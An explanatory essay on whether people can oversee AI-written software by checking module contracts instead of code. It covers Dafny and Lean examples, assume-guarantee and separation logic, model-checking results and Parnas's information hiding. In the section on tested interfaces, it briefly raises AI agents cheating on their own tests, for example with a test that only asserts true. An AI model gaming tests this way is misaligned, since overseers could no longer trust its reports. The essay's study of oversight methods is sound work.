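# Can overseers check AI-written software by verifying module interfaces instead of whole systems?

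## What does it mean to check software by its interfaces?

Programmers build large software from modules, which are parts that can be written and changed separately. A module may be a five-line function, a library used in thousands of programs, or a service running on its own computers. Each has an interface, which is everything about it that other modules may rely on: the names of its operations, the data that go in and out, and its effects on the world outside. Checking software by its interfaces means judging a program by what its modules guarantee to one another, without reading the code inside them.

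Engineers have long worked this way with other people's libraries. *Beyond Code* (Burns, Elbaum and colleagues, 2026), from a workshop of American computing researchers, reports that AI systems produce code faster than people can audit it. The new proposal is therefore to treat AI-written code the same way as those libraries. The overseer is the person or team who still has to decide whether the software may go into use.

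### A shop in four modules

In an online shop, for example, a client (the web page or phone app) calls an order service, the order service calls a payment service, and the payment service calls a database that holds each customer's balance. Calling a module means running one of its operations and using the result.

Here is the payment service's central operation, reduced to its arithmetic and written in Dafny, a language with its own proof checker. This version takes the balance as a number, while a real service would fetch it from the database and write it back.

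```
method Charge(balance: int, amount: int) returns (ok: bool, left: int)
{
  if amount <= balance { return true, balance - amount; }
  return false, balance;
}
```

The first line is part of the interface. It gives the operation's name, its two whole-number inputs, and its two outputs, a yes-or-no answer and the new balance. The lines between the braces are the body.

A caller needs to know more than the first line. It needs a specification, a statement of what a piece of software must do, in ordinary language or in logic. Most specifications are informal, something like this:

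> Charge takes the amount from the customer's balance and reports whether it worked.

That sentence leaves open what happens to the balance when a charge fails, and whether the amount may be negative. The second gap matters. Given a balance of 50 and an amount of −20, the body above reports success and leaves the customer with 70. A contract, which is a specification at an interface, closes both gaps:

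```
method Charge(balance: int, amount: int) returns (ok: bool, left: int)
  requires 0 < amount && 0 <= balance
  ensures  ok ==> left == balance - amount
  ensures  !ok ==> left == balance
  ensures  0 <= left
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, which the caller must make true before the call. The `ensures` lines are the postcondition, which the module then guarantees. (The arrow means "implies" and the exclamation mark means "not".) So the order service must send a positive amount, and the module guarantees that a successful charge removes exactly that amount, a failed one removes nothing, and no balance drops below zero. If the caller breaks the precondition, the module may crash, run forever or return any result at all without breaking the contract.

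MIT's *Reading 6* (2020), a course text on software construction, compares a routine's contract to a firewall between the routine and its callers. Callers don't need to read the routine's code, and its author can rewrite that code without asking them. The text's example is a routine that finds a number in a list. One version searches from the front and a faster one searches from both ends at once, so they give different answers when the number occurs twice. Whether one can safely replace the other depends on what callers rely on, and nobody can tell that from the routine unless someone has written it down. According to the text, many of the nastiest bugs come from misunderstandings about how code should behave at an interface. An interface fault is one that arises because two modules were written with conflicting assumptions about what passes between them.

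### Tests and proofs

A test runs a module on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one:

```
var ok, left := Charge(50, 20);
expect ok && left == 30;
```

This test checks one case. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* describes a stronger kind, the property-based test. A tool generates thousands of random inputs, still only a sample of the possible ones, and checks that a general rule holds for each, such as that no balance is negative.

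A machine-checked proof covers all of them. It is an argument in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker verifies every step. This one is in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs:

```
def charge (balance amount : Nat) : Nat :=
  if amount ≤ balance then balance - amount else balance

theorem charge_adds_nothing (balance amount : Nat) :
    charge balance amount ≤ balance := by
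  unfold charge; split <;> omega
```

The two lines that begin with `theorem` are the statement that, for all whole numbers from zero up, a charge never leaves the customer with more than before. The last line is the proof, which separates the two cases and uses an arithmetic procedure to prove each. Someone who wants to know what was proved can read the statement and skip the proof, which may be thousands of lines long in serious work. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that write verified programs, likewise divides a verified program into the implementation, the specification, and the proof material that connects them.

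Contracts let the checker work on one module at a time. Suppose the order service contains this:

```
method PlaceOrder(balance: int, price: int) returns (placed: bool, left: int)
  requires 0 < price && 0 <= balance
  ensures  placed ==> left == balance - price
{
  placed, left := Charge(balance, price);
}
```

When Dafny checks `PlaceOrder`, it uses the contract of `Charge` and ignores its body. This keeps checking fast and lets developers replace the body of `Charge` without invalidating the proof of `PlaceOrder`, as long as the new body meets the same contract.

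It also means that callers can rely only on what the contract states. The Dafny guide gives the example of a method meant to compute absolute values, whose only postcondition is that the result is not negative. A body that always returns zero passes. Similarly, a body for `Charge` that refuses every payment and returns the old balance satisfies all three `ensures` lines, even though the shop never takes any money. This is a vacuous specification, one that software can meet without doing what the specification's author wanted. Adding `ensures ok <==> amount <= balance` fixes the `Charge` contract by requiring the charge to succeed exactly when the balance covers the amount.

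### Who would read what

Module-by-module checking means judging a system by checking each module against its contract, without examining the whole. Under the proposal for AI-written software, people read the top-level requirement (say, that the customer pays exactly once for each order that ships) and the contracts between the modules. Machines check each module's code against its contract, and nobody reads the code. If an AI system rewrites the payment service, the overseer has nothing new to read unless the service's contract changed.

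In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argued that proving software correct used to cost more than the bugs it prevented. The seL4 operating-system kernel had 8,700 lines of C code, and its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. Kleppmann expected language models to remove most of that cost. Fabricated proof steps do little harm here, since the checker rejects a bad proof and the model tries again. People could then ignore AI-written code much as they ignore the machine code that a compiler produces. He did not expect bugs to vanish, and thought the hard part would become specifying the properties that people care about.

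The popular comparison to compilers, which also appears in an essay published by O'Reilly, makes the proposal look better than it is. A compiler starts from a program that already specifies what the software does in nearly every case, whereas a contract specifies only what its author thought to include. The first version of the contract for `Charge` left it to whoever wrote the body to decide whether the shop ever took money. Under this proposal, an AI system writes the body and no one reads the code.

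Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that writing specifications becomes the core of engineering. As a shortcut, he suggests using a slow program that is obviously correct as the specification for a fast one. He makes a bolder claim about combining modules. Two components can each pass their own tests and still fail together, but if each carries a proof against a shared specification, he writes, "the composition is guaranteed correct by construction." If that holds without qualification, the overseer's problem is largely solved. That depends heavily on whether the components really share a specification and whether it covers everything they do to each other.

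His main exhibit is zlib, a compression library inside countless other programs. Kim Morrison of the Lean Focused Research Organization had Claude, a general-purpose AI model, convert it to Lean. The result passed the library's existing tests, and the model then proved a theorem whose core is short:

```
decompress (compress data level) = ok data
```

The theorem guarantees that compressing data at any level and then decompressing it returns the original. Readers can understand this without knowing how compression works, which is the appeal of checking interfaces, but they also need to read the precondition. The February theorem covered only data smaller than a gibibyte, a limit the AI chose because it sufficed for the proof. In June slides from Lean (2026), the caller sets the limit instead. The theorem is also weaker than it looks, because it would hold for a "compressor" that left its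 input unchanged. The evidence that the new library behaves like the old one comes from the tests. De Moura himself calls zlib simpler than a database engine or a distributed system.

Brando Miranda's *Asking the Right Question* (2026) connects the same division of labour to scalable oversight, the search for ways people can supervise AI work that is too large or difficult to check directly. The verifier checks the answer while the human checks the question. Miranda adds that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof, presumably because people stop checking.

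Working programmers tend to arrive at the proposal because they are exhausted by code review. Ankit Jain, in *How to Kill the Code Review*, cites data from more than 10,000 developers showing that teams that use AI heavily merge 98% more changes and that their review time rises by 91%. Jain, who runs a company that sells tools to such teams, wants people to approve specifications, constraints and acceptance criteria and leave the changes themselves to machines. The programmer who blogs as ezyang (2026) is more moderate, arguing that current models rarely make small local mistakes, so human attention should go to what is hard to change later: public interfaces, the overall architecture, and where the module boundaries fall. Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026) describes a retreat where one participant would outsource everything except the acceptance criteria. Nobody in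 the room could cite data on how many defects human code review catches, so the evidence for the practice that interface checking would replace is also weak.

### Tested, reviewed or proved

These people mean different things by "checked". The proposal has three versions of varying strength, which differ in what safeguards apply before a module's unread code reaches the customer.

With **tested interfaces**, people read the interfaces and trust tests for the rest. *Vibe code isn't meant to be reviewed*, from the software consultancy Monadical, recommends that humans write interface packages containing the contracts, the data shapes and the most important tests. AI writes the implementation packages, which are labelled as AI-written and get only a glance in review, and which anyone may delete and regenerate. Implementation packages may depend on interface packages, but not the reverse. The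 security company StrongDM goes further. According to Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, no human there writes or reviews code, and engineers instead design specifications and curate test scenarios. The obvious danger is that the AI also writes the tests. Willison, writing about StrongDM, notes that such tests help only if the agents don't cheat, since a test that consists of `assert true` passes on any code. To address this, Jain proposes deriving the tests from the specification before any code exists.

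With **reviewed contracts**, people read fuller specifications and other AI systems judge whether the code meets them. Pandey's *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard* describes such a process at Salesforce. One agent looks for flaws in the plan, a table links each success criterion to code and tests, and several reviewing agents criticise the result separately before examining one another's findings. A judge agent may change a pass to a fail, but not the reverse. On the feature Pandey reports, the one question that reached a human was a suitable one, namely whether unlinking a data field should remove the whole value or only the linked part. However, the reviewers are language models and may fail on the same things as the model that wrote the code.

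*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk from OpenAI, reports that the company's review model, which examines every internal code change, does significantly better when given the whole repository than when given only the change. This suggests that code outside the part under review contains useful information, which makes it harder to justify reviewing one piece at a time. However, a change is not an interface, and a good contract might have supplied the missing context.

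Human review of contracts does catch some errors. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, Farchi (2026) specified a bank-transfer service, had an AI system write the program, and did not read the program. The AI system also drafted the formal contracts, but omitted the condition that the money must come from an account belonging to the stated user. Farchi noticed the omission on review. The proof that transfers preserve the total amount of money could not have exposed it, because a transfer from someone else's account also preserves the total. That proof covered only the specification, and only checks during simulated runs connected the proof to the program.

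With **proved contracts**, a proof checker verifies that the code meets its contract. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents wrote all the theories, proofs and code, while a human reviewed only the specifications. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), one person, Hickey, directed AI agents for five weeks to build a compiler, a small multitasking system and a processor design that was sent for manufacture. Hickey read no proofs and reviewed only whether the checker accepted them and whether the statements they proved were the intended ones.

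People still have to judge the trusted base, which is everything a proof takes for granted: the specification, the model of the machine, and the proof checker. The checker is the least worrying of these. De Moura explains to Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that a result in Lean depends on a small kernel, not the larger system around it, and that several independent checkers can examine the same proof. People may not have to read every specification either. *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* argues that if one proof system covers every layer of a system, from application to hardware, people need to trust only the top and bottom specifications, because a harmful mismatch between two middle layers would make one of the proofs fail. The overseer of a fully proved shop could then skip reading the contract for `Charge`.

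Few systems come close to that. In the design that Hickey first submitted, 288 of the processor's 902 one-bit storage cells came from proof-checked sources, and agents wrote the rest in an ordinary hardware language. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), where AI agents wrote security software under a prover's control, standard test data, trials against other implementations and human review of specifications caught defects that proof had missed. Proof also requires a formal specification, and one may not exist. *Specifications Don't Exist*, from the formal verification company Galois, lists compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and small operating-system kernels as the systems that have natural specifications, and online shops are not among them. Imperial College London warns that for messy applications, the formal specification may be longer and harder to write than the program.

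### What has to be true

An overseer who approves the shop on its contracts alone is relying on three conditions.

1. **The contracts together imply what the overseer wants.** The contract for `Charge` covers one call. The requirement that a customer pay exactly once covers the whole life of an order, which may involve many calls to several modules. Getting from the contracts to the requirement takes an argument of its own, and logicians have rules for when such an argument is valid.

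2. **Each module meets its contract.** Here the three strengths come apart. Tests support this condition for the inputs somebody tried, AI reviewers support it as far as their judgement is good, and a proof establishes it for every input the precondition allows, given the trusted base.

3. **Nothing important lies outside the contracts.** The contract for `Charge` concerns a few numbers. It has no line about how long a charge takes or whether card details end up in a log file. Nor does it mention the accounting tool that reads the payment service's database table directly and will break when someone renames a column. That last case is a hidden dependency, a way in which one module relies on another that no interface states. De Moura gives an example from encryption: a library passes every test, but its running time varies with the secret key, so an attacker with a stopwatch can learn the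 key. He is right that a proof of constant running time would catch this. It would do so because somebody had put running time in the specification, and without that line the same library could pass its proof as easily as its tests.

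## When do separate checks of modules prove something about the whole?

An overseer who approves software based on its contracts needs a way to get from statements about single modules to a statement about the whole system. The standard method starts from the Hoare triple, which Tony Hoare introduced in 1969. It is written {P} C {Q}, where P is a precondition, C is a piece of program and Q is a postcondition. *The "Hoare Logic" of CSP, and All That* (Lamport and Schneider, 1984) describes the triple as a relation of partial correctness, meaning that if C starts in a state where P is true, and C finishes, then Q is true at the end. For instance, {balance = 50} left := balance − 20 {left = 30} is a true triple. A triple is also true if its program never finishes, because there is no end state in which Q could be false.

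When a program does one thing at a time, most of the reasoning from separate module checks to the whole program uses two rules. In each rule, the statement below the line follows once someone has proved the statements above it.

```
{P} C1 {R}     {R} C2 {Q}
-------------------------
     {P} C1; C2 {Q}

              {P} body {Q}
-----------------------------------------
{P for these inputs} call {Q for these inputs}
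```

The first rule chains two steps together when the first ends in a state from which the second may start. The second rule covers method calls. A verifier proves once that a method's body meets its contract for every input the precondition allows, and each caller then uses the contract with its own values filled in.

Suppose the shop's order service charges first for the goods and then for delivery:

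```
method PlaceOrder(balance: int, price: int, delivery: int)
  returns (placed: bool, left: int)
  requires 0 < price && 0 <= delivery && 0 <= balance
{
  placed, left := Charge(balance, price);
  if placed { placed, left := Charge(left, delivery); }
}
```

The first call meets both parts of the precondition of `Charge`, a positive amount and a balance of at least zero. The second call meets the balance requirement because the first guarantees `0 <= left`, but it may not meet the amount requirement, since delivery may be free and `Charge` does not accept zero. Dafny finds this interface fault when it checks the caller, and rejects the second call using only the contract of `Charge`.

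The same few lines contain a worse fault. If the customer can afford the goods but not the delivery, the first charge succeeds, the second fails, and the customer has paid for an order that the shop never placed. Every call to `Charge` has met its contract. Dafny reports no error until someone adds `ensures !placed ==> left == balance` to `PlaceOrder`, and then the proof fails. The call rule lets each module's proof rely on the contracts of the modules it calls, but the only properties it proves of the whole program are those someone has written in the top-level contract.

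Methods can also call each other in a circle. The checker may then assume each method's contract while it checks the other's body. This is sound for partial correctness, which means that a call meets its contract if it finishes. A call that finishes contains a finite nest of further calls. The innermost calls make no others, so their contracts hold without any assumption. The contracts therefore hold for the calls that made them, and so on outwards. However, two methods that only call each other also pass, because neither ever finishes. To exclude them, Dafny requires a quantity that decreases with every call and cannot decrease forever.

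### Modules that run at the same time

A precondition and a postcondition describe the start and end of a call, but not what else may happen in between. In a real shop, the order service, the payment service and the database all run at once. The remedy is to specify what a module guarantees as long as its surroundings behave in a stated way. Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy published an early version of this approach in 1981, and Cliff Jones published another in 1983.

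*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) shows why checking a module separately can require an assumption about the other modules. Its example is a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a and b. One process subtracts b from a whenever a is larger, and the other subtracts a from b whenever b is larger, until the two are equal. If a programmer rewrites the first process to copy b and then subtract the copy in a separate step, the new version is incorrect on its own, because b could change between the steps. It is still correct when run with the second process, which never changes b while a is larger. The check of the first process therefore needs the assumption that b does not change while a is larger than b. This is shorter than a full description of the second process, and in larger programs any saving from separate checks comes from that difference in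 length.

Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008), in *Learning to divide and conquer*, write such a specification as ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩, meaning that any system which contains the module M and satisfies the assumption A also satisfies the property P. The simplest assume-guarantee rule for two modules running side by side is then:

```
⟨A⟩ M1 ⟨P⟩         M1 gives P if its surroundings satisfy A
⟨true⟩ M2 ⟨A⟩      M2 satisfies A, with nothing assumed
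---------------------
⟨true⟩ M1 ∥ M2 ⟨P⟩    together they give P
```

In the shop, P could be "no parcel leaves before the shop has the money". The order service, M1, ships a parcel when it receives a "paid" message. The assumption A is that the payment service, M2, sends that message only after taking the money. The two services can be checked separately, each without the other's code.

Often the dependence runs both ways. The payment service may in turn rely on the order service never to reuse an order number. Neither module can then go first, and the rule has to become circular. With E for each module's assumption and G for its guarantee, it looks like this:

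```
E1 ▷ G1
E2 ▷ G2
G1 and G2 together imply E1 and E2
----------------------------------
G1 and G2 both hold
```

The triangle means that the guarantee stays true at least one step longer than the assumption does, which is stronger than "implies". Both guarantees hold at the start of a run. If both have held up to some step, then both assumptions have too, so both guarantees also hold at the next step, and so on for as long as the system runs.

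Checks of single modules can establish the first two premises but not the third, which concerns all the contracts at once. An overseer's first condition requires an argument for this third premise. That argument is usually far smaller than a proof about the whole program because it doesn't involve any code, but a person or a machine still has to carry it out.

### Why "eventually" breaks the circle

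Abadi and Lamport test the circular rule on two tiny processes. The variables c and d both start at 0.

```
process C:  repeat forever   c := d
process D:  repeat forever   d := c
```

The first property is that c and d are always 0. Process C guarantees that c stays at 0 as long as d does, and process D guarantees that d stays at 0 as long as c does. The conclusion that both stay at 0 is correct, because the first process to change its variable would break its guarantee while its assumption still held, and neither process does that.

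Now suppose c and d must each eventually become 1. Process C satisfies its half because it will copy d if d ever becomes and stays 1, and process D satisfies its half for the same reason. But the processes keep copying each other's 0 forever, so neither variable ever becomes 1. The step-by-step argument doesn't work here because it relies on a first violation, and these violations, which Abadi and Lamport call "sins of omission", happen at no particular instant.

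The first kind of property is a safety property, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. If a run violates it, one can point to the step at which it did. The second is a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens, and no finite stretch of a run can refute it, because the good thing may still be coming. (Secrecy fits neither class, since it depends on what an observer could learn by comparing several runs.)

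*A Logical View of Composition* states the circular principle as "M2 implies M1, and M1 implies M2, therefore both M1 and M2". This is a fallacy in ordinary logic, since two false statements also imply each other. The paper gets a valid rule by using a different logic, restricting it to safety properties, and requiring M1 and M2 to specify separate processes.

The shop can fail in the same way as the copying processes. Suppose the order service ships the parcel when payment is confirmed, and the payment service charges the customer when shipment is confirmed. Each will act if the other does, so both wait forever. No parcel leaves unpaid, so the safety property holds, but the customer gets nothing. The overseer's requirement that a customer pay exactly once combines a safety property (at most once) with a liveness property (at least once).

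One solution is to replace "eventually" with a deadline. "By step ten" is a safety property, because by step ten one can see whether it has failed. Suppose process C must set c to 1 by step ten if d is 1 by step ten. C now fails its own check, because if d becomes 1 exactly at step ten, C has no time to copy it. Checking either module separately now exposes the fault that both checks missed before. However, the contracts and the proof must now account for time. Another solution is to ensure that at least one module acts without waiting for the other. More complicated versions of the rule do allow liveness guarantees, though Abadi and Lamport find the reasoning easiest when the assumptions are safety properties.

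De Moura's claim that proved components compose correctly "by construction" therefore holds for safety properties, once someone has shown that the contracts satisfy each other's assumptions. For liveness properties, the claim also needs an argument that no collection of module proofs contains.

### Who may change what

The circular rule has a second condition. According to *Composition* (Lamport, 1998), the rule holds, roughly, if each module's guarantee and its assumption concern changes to different variables. If two modules can both write to the same variable, "the first process to break its guarantee" may no longer have a clear meaning.

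Programs don't respect this condition by default. Two names in a program may refer to the same piece of memory, so a method that changes `payer` may also change `alice`. A proof that ignored this would be wrong, and a proof that considered every possible overlap would be enormous. John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed separation logic around 2000 to deal with the problem. Its central principle is the frame rule:

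```
     {P} C {Q}
-------------------
{P * R} C {Q * R}
```

The star means "and, in a separate part of memory". The rule lets a proof about C ignore everything that C cannot touch. If charging Alice 20 turns a balance of 50 into 30, then:

```
{alice ↦ 50  *  bob ↦ 70}  charge(alice, 20)  {alice ↦ 30  *  bob ↦ 70}
```

The contract didn't need to mention Bob. The frame rule is valid because a triple in separation logic, unlike an ordinary one, also guarantees that C uses no existing memory beyond what P describes. (C must also not change any program variables that appear in R.) In a shop with a million accounts, the contract for one charge describes only one account, and the frame rule shows that the other 999,999 stay unchanged.

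Deciding what counts as "everything else" is hard. Lamport gives the example of the statement x := x + 1. The obvious reading, that it changes only x, is too strict for a program that stores a large x as two smaller numbers, a high half and a low half, because the program has to change those numbers to implement the statement. A module's contract therefore has to limit what the module changes without naming storage that the module is supposed to hide.

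Separate checks prove much less when modules share state. Suppose two copies of the order service charge Alice 20 at the same moment. Both read a balance of 50, subtract 20, and write 30. Each copy, viewed alone, did what the contract describes, but Alice has two orders and has paid for only one.

This program can't be proved correct in separation logic, because the logic's basic rule for running two pieces of code side by side requires each to use a separate part of memory, and both pieces need Alice's balance. The usual fix is to add a lock, which only one piece of code can hold at a time, and an invariant, a statement that is true whenever the lock is free. Code that takes the lock may assume the invariant and must restore it before releasing the lock.

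The repaired proof is sound, but its contracts are weaker. If the invariant is only that the balance is not negative, the order service can no longer rely on the balance of 50 that it just read. A guarantee like `left == balance - price` now has to refer to the balance at the moment when the payment service holds the lock, which makes it harder to write and read. The proof also covers only the memory it describes. The shop's balances are in a database on another machine, so the frame rule covers them only if someone has modeled the database and every program that writes to it.

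### The arithmetic of the gain

For systems that run many things at once, the usual automatic method is model checking, in which a program explores every state that a finite model can reach. A state is one combination of values for everything the model keeps track of. Ten modules with 1,000 states each have up to 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, joint states. A machine that examined a billion states per second would need about 30 trillion years to examine that many. Checking the ten modules separately would involve only 10,000 states, which the same machine could examine in a fraction of a second.

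Both figures make the method look better than it is. Communication between modules rules out many of the joint combinations, so the real number is often well below 10³⁰. The checker also has to combine each module with an assumption about the other modules. If each assumption is a machine with 50 states, each module has up to 50,000 states to explore and the ten together have up to 500,000, which is still trivial. But if an assumption has to describe the other nine modules in full, it may have 10²⁷ states, and combining it with the module brings the total back to 10³⁰. Someone also has to find the assumptions and show that the other modules satisfy them.

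Păsăreanu and colleagues automated the search for assumptions. Their program proposes an assumption, a model checker tests it against the modules, and the program uses any counterexample to improve it. They tried this on a model of flight software for NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers, in which several users compete for resources. The property to check was that the rover never drives and communicates at the same time. With three users, the learned assumption grew to 377 states and the run hit its limit of 30 minutes or one gigabyte of memory. A second version of the program started with a small part of the interface between the modules and added to it only when a counterexample required it. This version found an adequate assumption with 8 states in 12 seconds.

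### Does the gain appear in practice?

Nobody could test the method on a large scale while people had to write assumptions by hand. In *Breaking up is hard to do*, Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008) did so by using automatic learning to generate the assumptions. For a set of systems and properties, they tried every way of dividing each system's modules into two groups (ten modules allow 511 divisions). They compared modular checking with whole-system checking in two different verification tools, then added more copies of repeated tasks to find the size at which each approach failed.

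The split approach handled larger systems than the whole-system check in only a few cases, and those systems were only a few sizes larger. The researchers call the results "discouraging". They tried every two-way split, so an unlucky choice of split cannot explain the results. Splitting the systems into three or more groups, or using assumptions written by someone who understood the design, might have worked better.

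Păsăreanu and colleagues, including Cobleigh, concluded in a paper from the same year that the approach can be "significantly more scalable", but their timings support a narrower claim. They compared their best learning method with the whole-system check on 16 combinations of property and system size, deliberately including several properties that had given learning trouble before. The whole-system check was faster in 15 of the 16, often by more than twenty times. For a model of a petrol station with five customers, it took 0.78 seconds and the compositional method took 47. The exception was the Mars rover model with six users, where the whole-system check ran out of memory after ten minutes and the compositional method finished in 92 seconds. This case matters more than the count suggests, because nobody needs a more sophisticated method for problems that take less than a second, but it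 is only one case.

Lamport, who had helped to prove the circular rule, came to think that people overrated the whole approach, and calls it "rather silly" in a note on *Composition*. The 1998 paper compares it to analysing a bridge by dividing it into smaller bridges, whereas engineers divide their calculations in whatever way makes the mathematics easy. Every proof already consists of smaller proofs, and requiring these to match the system's processes rules out better divisions. It also adds work, since someone has to invent the assumptions and check the extra premises. Lamport argues that, in the best case, the steps are exactly the same as in a direct proof.

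Lamport also gives a rough rule for how long such proofs are. They rely on an invariant, which here means a statement that stays true in every state the system can reach. The length of the proof is proportional to the length of the system's description multiplied by the length of the invariant. The invariant itself grows with the description, so doubling the description quadruples the proof. Lamport compares two protocols for keeping copies of memory consistent, one with a description of 50 lines and the other, for a new computer, with 1,900. He expected the second proof to be about 1,500 times as long as the first. If the 1,900 lines fell into ten independent parts, the proof would be a tenth as long. But parts that communicate don't separate this way, because each part's invariant has to include the others' variables.

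Lamport allows two exceptions. Splitting is worthwhile when it makes the pieces small enough for a computer to check automatically, and it is unavoidable when a component will be used in several different systems. Under the proposal for AI-written software, machines write the proofs and AI systems keep rewriting the code around each module, so both exceptions apply and the objection is much weaker. Lamport also considers the effort of proving a system once, not of updating the proof after each change. If an AI system rewrites the payment service every week, a proof that follows the module boundaries needs repair in one place, whereas a direct proof may need repair anywhere.

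The objection is still right that inventing assumptions takes work, but this is less of a problem for an overseer than it may seem. A wrong assumption can't affect the result, because the rule requires a proof that the other modules satisfy it, and that proof would fail. People therefore don't have to read the 377-state assumption, or even the 8-state one, as long as they have read the property being proved about the whole system and a checker has confirmed every premise. Tests and AI reviewers don't provide this guarantee, so if they replace the proofs, an unread assumption may be false.

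### Where to cut

Because so much depends on the size of the assumptions, researchers have worked hard on how to divide a system into modules. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998), in *You assume, we guarantee*, tried assume-guarantee reasoning on large problems and found that success depended on constructing suitable simplified stand-ins for the modules. Zhu, He and colleagues, in *Data Mining Based Decomposition for Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, call the search for a good division a "vexing problem".

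In *Learning-based Symbolic Assume-guarantee Reasoning with Automatic Decomposition*, Nam and Alur let a program choose how to divide a system. The program ignores the designers' modules and sorts the system's variables into groups of similar size, so that as few variables as possible matter to more than one group. On models with around 100 variables, this sometimes cut time or memory use by two or three orders of magnitude, and it solved some problems that could not be solved before. In other cases the assumptions grew too large and the method did badly. Nam and Alur concluded that dividing a system by hand, or along its visible structure, seemed unnecessary. They also point out that the division in a system's description need not be the one that suits the proof.

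*Recomposition* (2024) breaks a system into small parts and regroups them into new components chosen for the proof. *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) covers what groups of factory robots can achieve together. There, separate checks of modules handled noticeably more complex systems than a check of the full model.

The successes are more encouraging than the 2008 results, but they come from examples that the researchers chose. Nobody seems to have repeated Cobleigh and colleagues' exhaustive comparison using the newer methods. The successes also concern models of designs, which are far smaller than the programs that implement them. Lamport warns that a proof about such a model cannot detect errors in details that the model leaves out.

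A recent example is a proof about cache coherence, which belongs to the same family of problems as Lamport's 1,900 lines. Each core of a processor keeps its own copies of parts of memory in a cache, and a cache coherence protocol stops the cores from working with conflicting copies. In the standard MSI protocol, a cache's copy is Modified (this cache has changed it), Shared (others may hold it too) or Invalid. Earlier proofs needed dozens or hundreds of invariants that covered all the caches at once. *Towards composable proofs of cache coherence protocols* (2026) proves two simpler protocols correct, one with only the states M and I and one with only S and I, and then proves that MSI behaves as their combination. The proof needs only a small set of invariants. Each is about a single cache, its parent in the memory system and the memory itself, and none compares one cache with another. Lean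 has checked the entire proof.

The proof shows that separate arguments can replace a large global one in a field where global invariants had been the norm, but it covers a textbook protocol rather than the full design of a commercial chip. It also supports part of Lamport's case. The local invariants follow the hardware, one cache at a time, but the main division is between two patterns of behaviour, and every cache takes part in both, so an engineer could replace a cache but not "the MI part" of the machine. The easiest proof of a whole system may therefore rest on statements other than the contracts at the module boundaries, which are what an overseer would naturally read.

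## How much of a module's behaviour can its interface really hide?

Whether an overseer can safely ignore the code behind a contract depends partly on how the designer divided the program into modules. Parnas showed this in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972) by dividing one small program in two ways. The program takes a list of lines, such as titles, and makes an index that lets a reader look up each line by any of its words. It first produces every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, so "Checking large programs" also gives "large programs Checking" and "programs Checking large". It then prints all the shifts in alphabetical order.

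The obvious design follows the flowchart, with one module for each step. Input stores the lines in memory, four characters to a machine word. Circular Shift builds a table of where each shift begins, Alphabetizer sorts that table, Output prints the result, and Master Control runs the others in order. The modules share these tables, so the table layout is their interface.

The other design adds a Line Storage module, and only that module's code depends on how the lines are stored. The other modules call operations such as `CHAR(r,w,c)`, which returns character c of word w in line r. Circular Shifter offers similar operations for the shifts, as if it held a complete list of them, whether or not it does. Alphabetizer offers `ITH(i)`, which returns the position of the shift that comes ith in alphabetical order.

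Parnas then listed five decisions that a programmer might later want to change, and worked out which modules each change would affect.

| Change | Flowchart design | Design with Line Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Read a different input format | Input | Input |
| Stop keeping all lines in main memory | Every module | Line Storage |
| Pack the characters differently | Every module | Line Storage |
| Store the shifts themselves, not an index to them | Circular Shift, Alphabetizer, Output | Circular Shifter |
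| Sort bit by bit or on demand, not all at once | Alphabetizer, Output | Alphabetizer |

The better design uses information hiding. The designer lists the decisions that are difficult, or that are likely to change, and gives each one to a module that hides it from the others. A module's interface should reveal as little as possible about how the module works.

The table illustrates Parnas's argument but doesn't test it, because he chose the changes and the better design hides exactly the decisions they alter. A change that nobody foresaw can still affect many modules. For example, if each title in the index needed a page number beside it, Input would have to read the number, Line Storage would have to keep it, and Output would have to print it. Parnas also calls it a subjective judgement that the better design is easier to understand one module at a time, and the program he is judging is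 small enough for a good programmer to write in a week or two.

Even in this small program, Parnas found what he called a design error in one of his own interfaces. The specification of Circular Shifter set an order for the shifts that no other module needed. This ruled out a version that produced the shifts in alphabetical order, which would have left Alphabetizer with nothing to do. The first contract for `Charge` had the opposite fault of promising too little. A contract has to state everything that callers need, and each further promise rules out an otherwise acceptable way to write the body.

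Information hiding does not prevent modules from competing for memory or slowing each other down at run time, a limit that matters more to an overseer than to a programmer. Parnas points out that the two designs could produce identical programs once assembled. They differ in what people have to know to write, change or understand the code. Parnas designed Alphabetizer so that its users could not detect when the sorting happened. They cannot detect it from the values the module returns, but they could by timing the calls, because some calls to `ITH` take longer if the module sorts on demand.

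### How far a change can travel

To find out how well real systems are divided, researchers draw up a design structure matrix. This is a square table with a row and a column for every part of the program, and a mark wherever the part in the row depends directly on the part in the column. Here is the matrix for the online shop, with each module also counted as depending on itself:

```
            client   order   payment   database
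client         1       1        .          .
order          .       1        1          .
payment        .       .        1          1
database       .       .        .          1
```

According to *How maintainable is the Firefox codebase?*, a later study, an ideal system has many dependencies within its modules and few between them. In a matrix of dependencies between source files, such a system appears as dense squares along the diagonal with little outside them.

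A change can also spread through indirect dependencies. The client never calls the database, but a change to the database could affect the payment service, then the order service, and finally the client. Multiplying the matrix by itself finds all the paths of up to two steps, and multiplying again finds those of up to three. The propagation cost is the share of cells that have a mark once every path is included. In the shop, counting each module as reaching itself, the client can reach four modules, the order service three, the payment service two and the database one. That makes 10 cells out of 16, so a change to one module could affect 62.5% of the modules on average, including the changed one.

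A single new dependency can raise this figure sharply. If the database also called the client, say to announce a new balance, the four modules would form a loop. Every module could then reach every other, so the propagation cost would be 100%.

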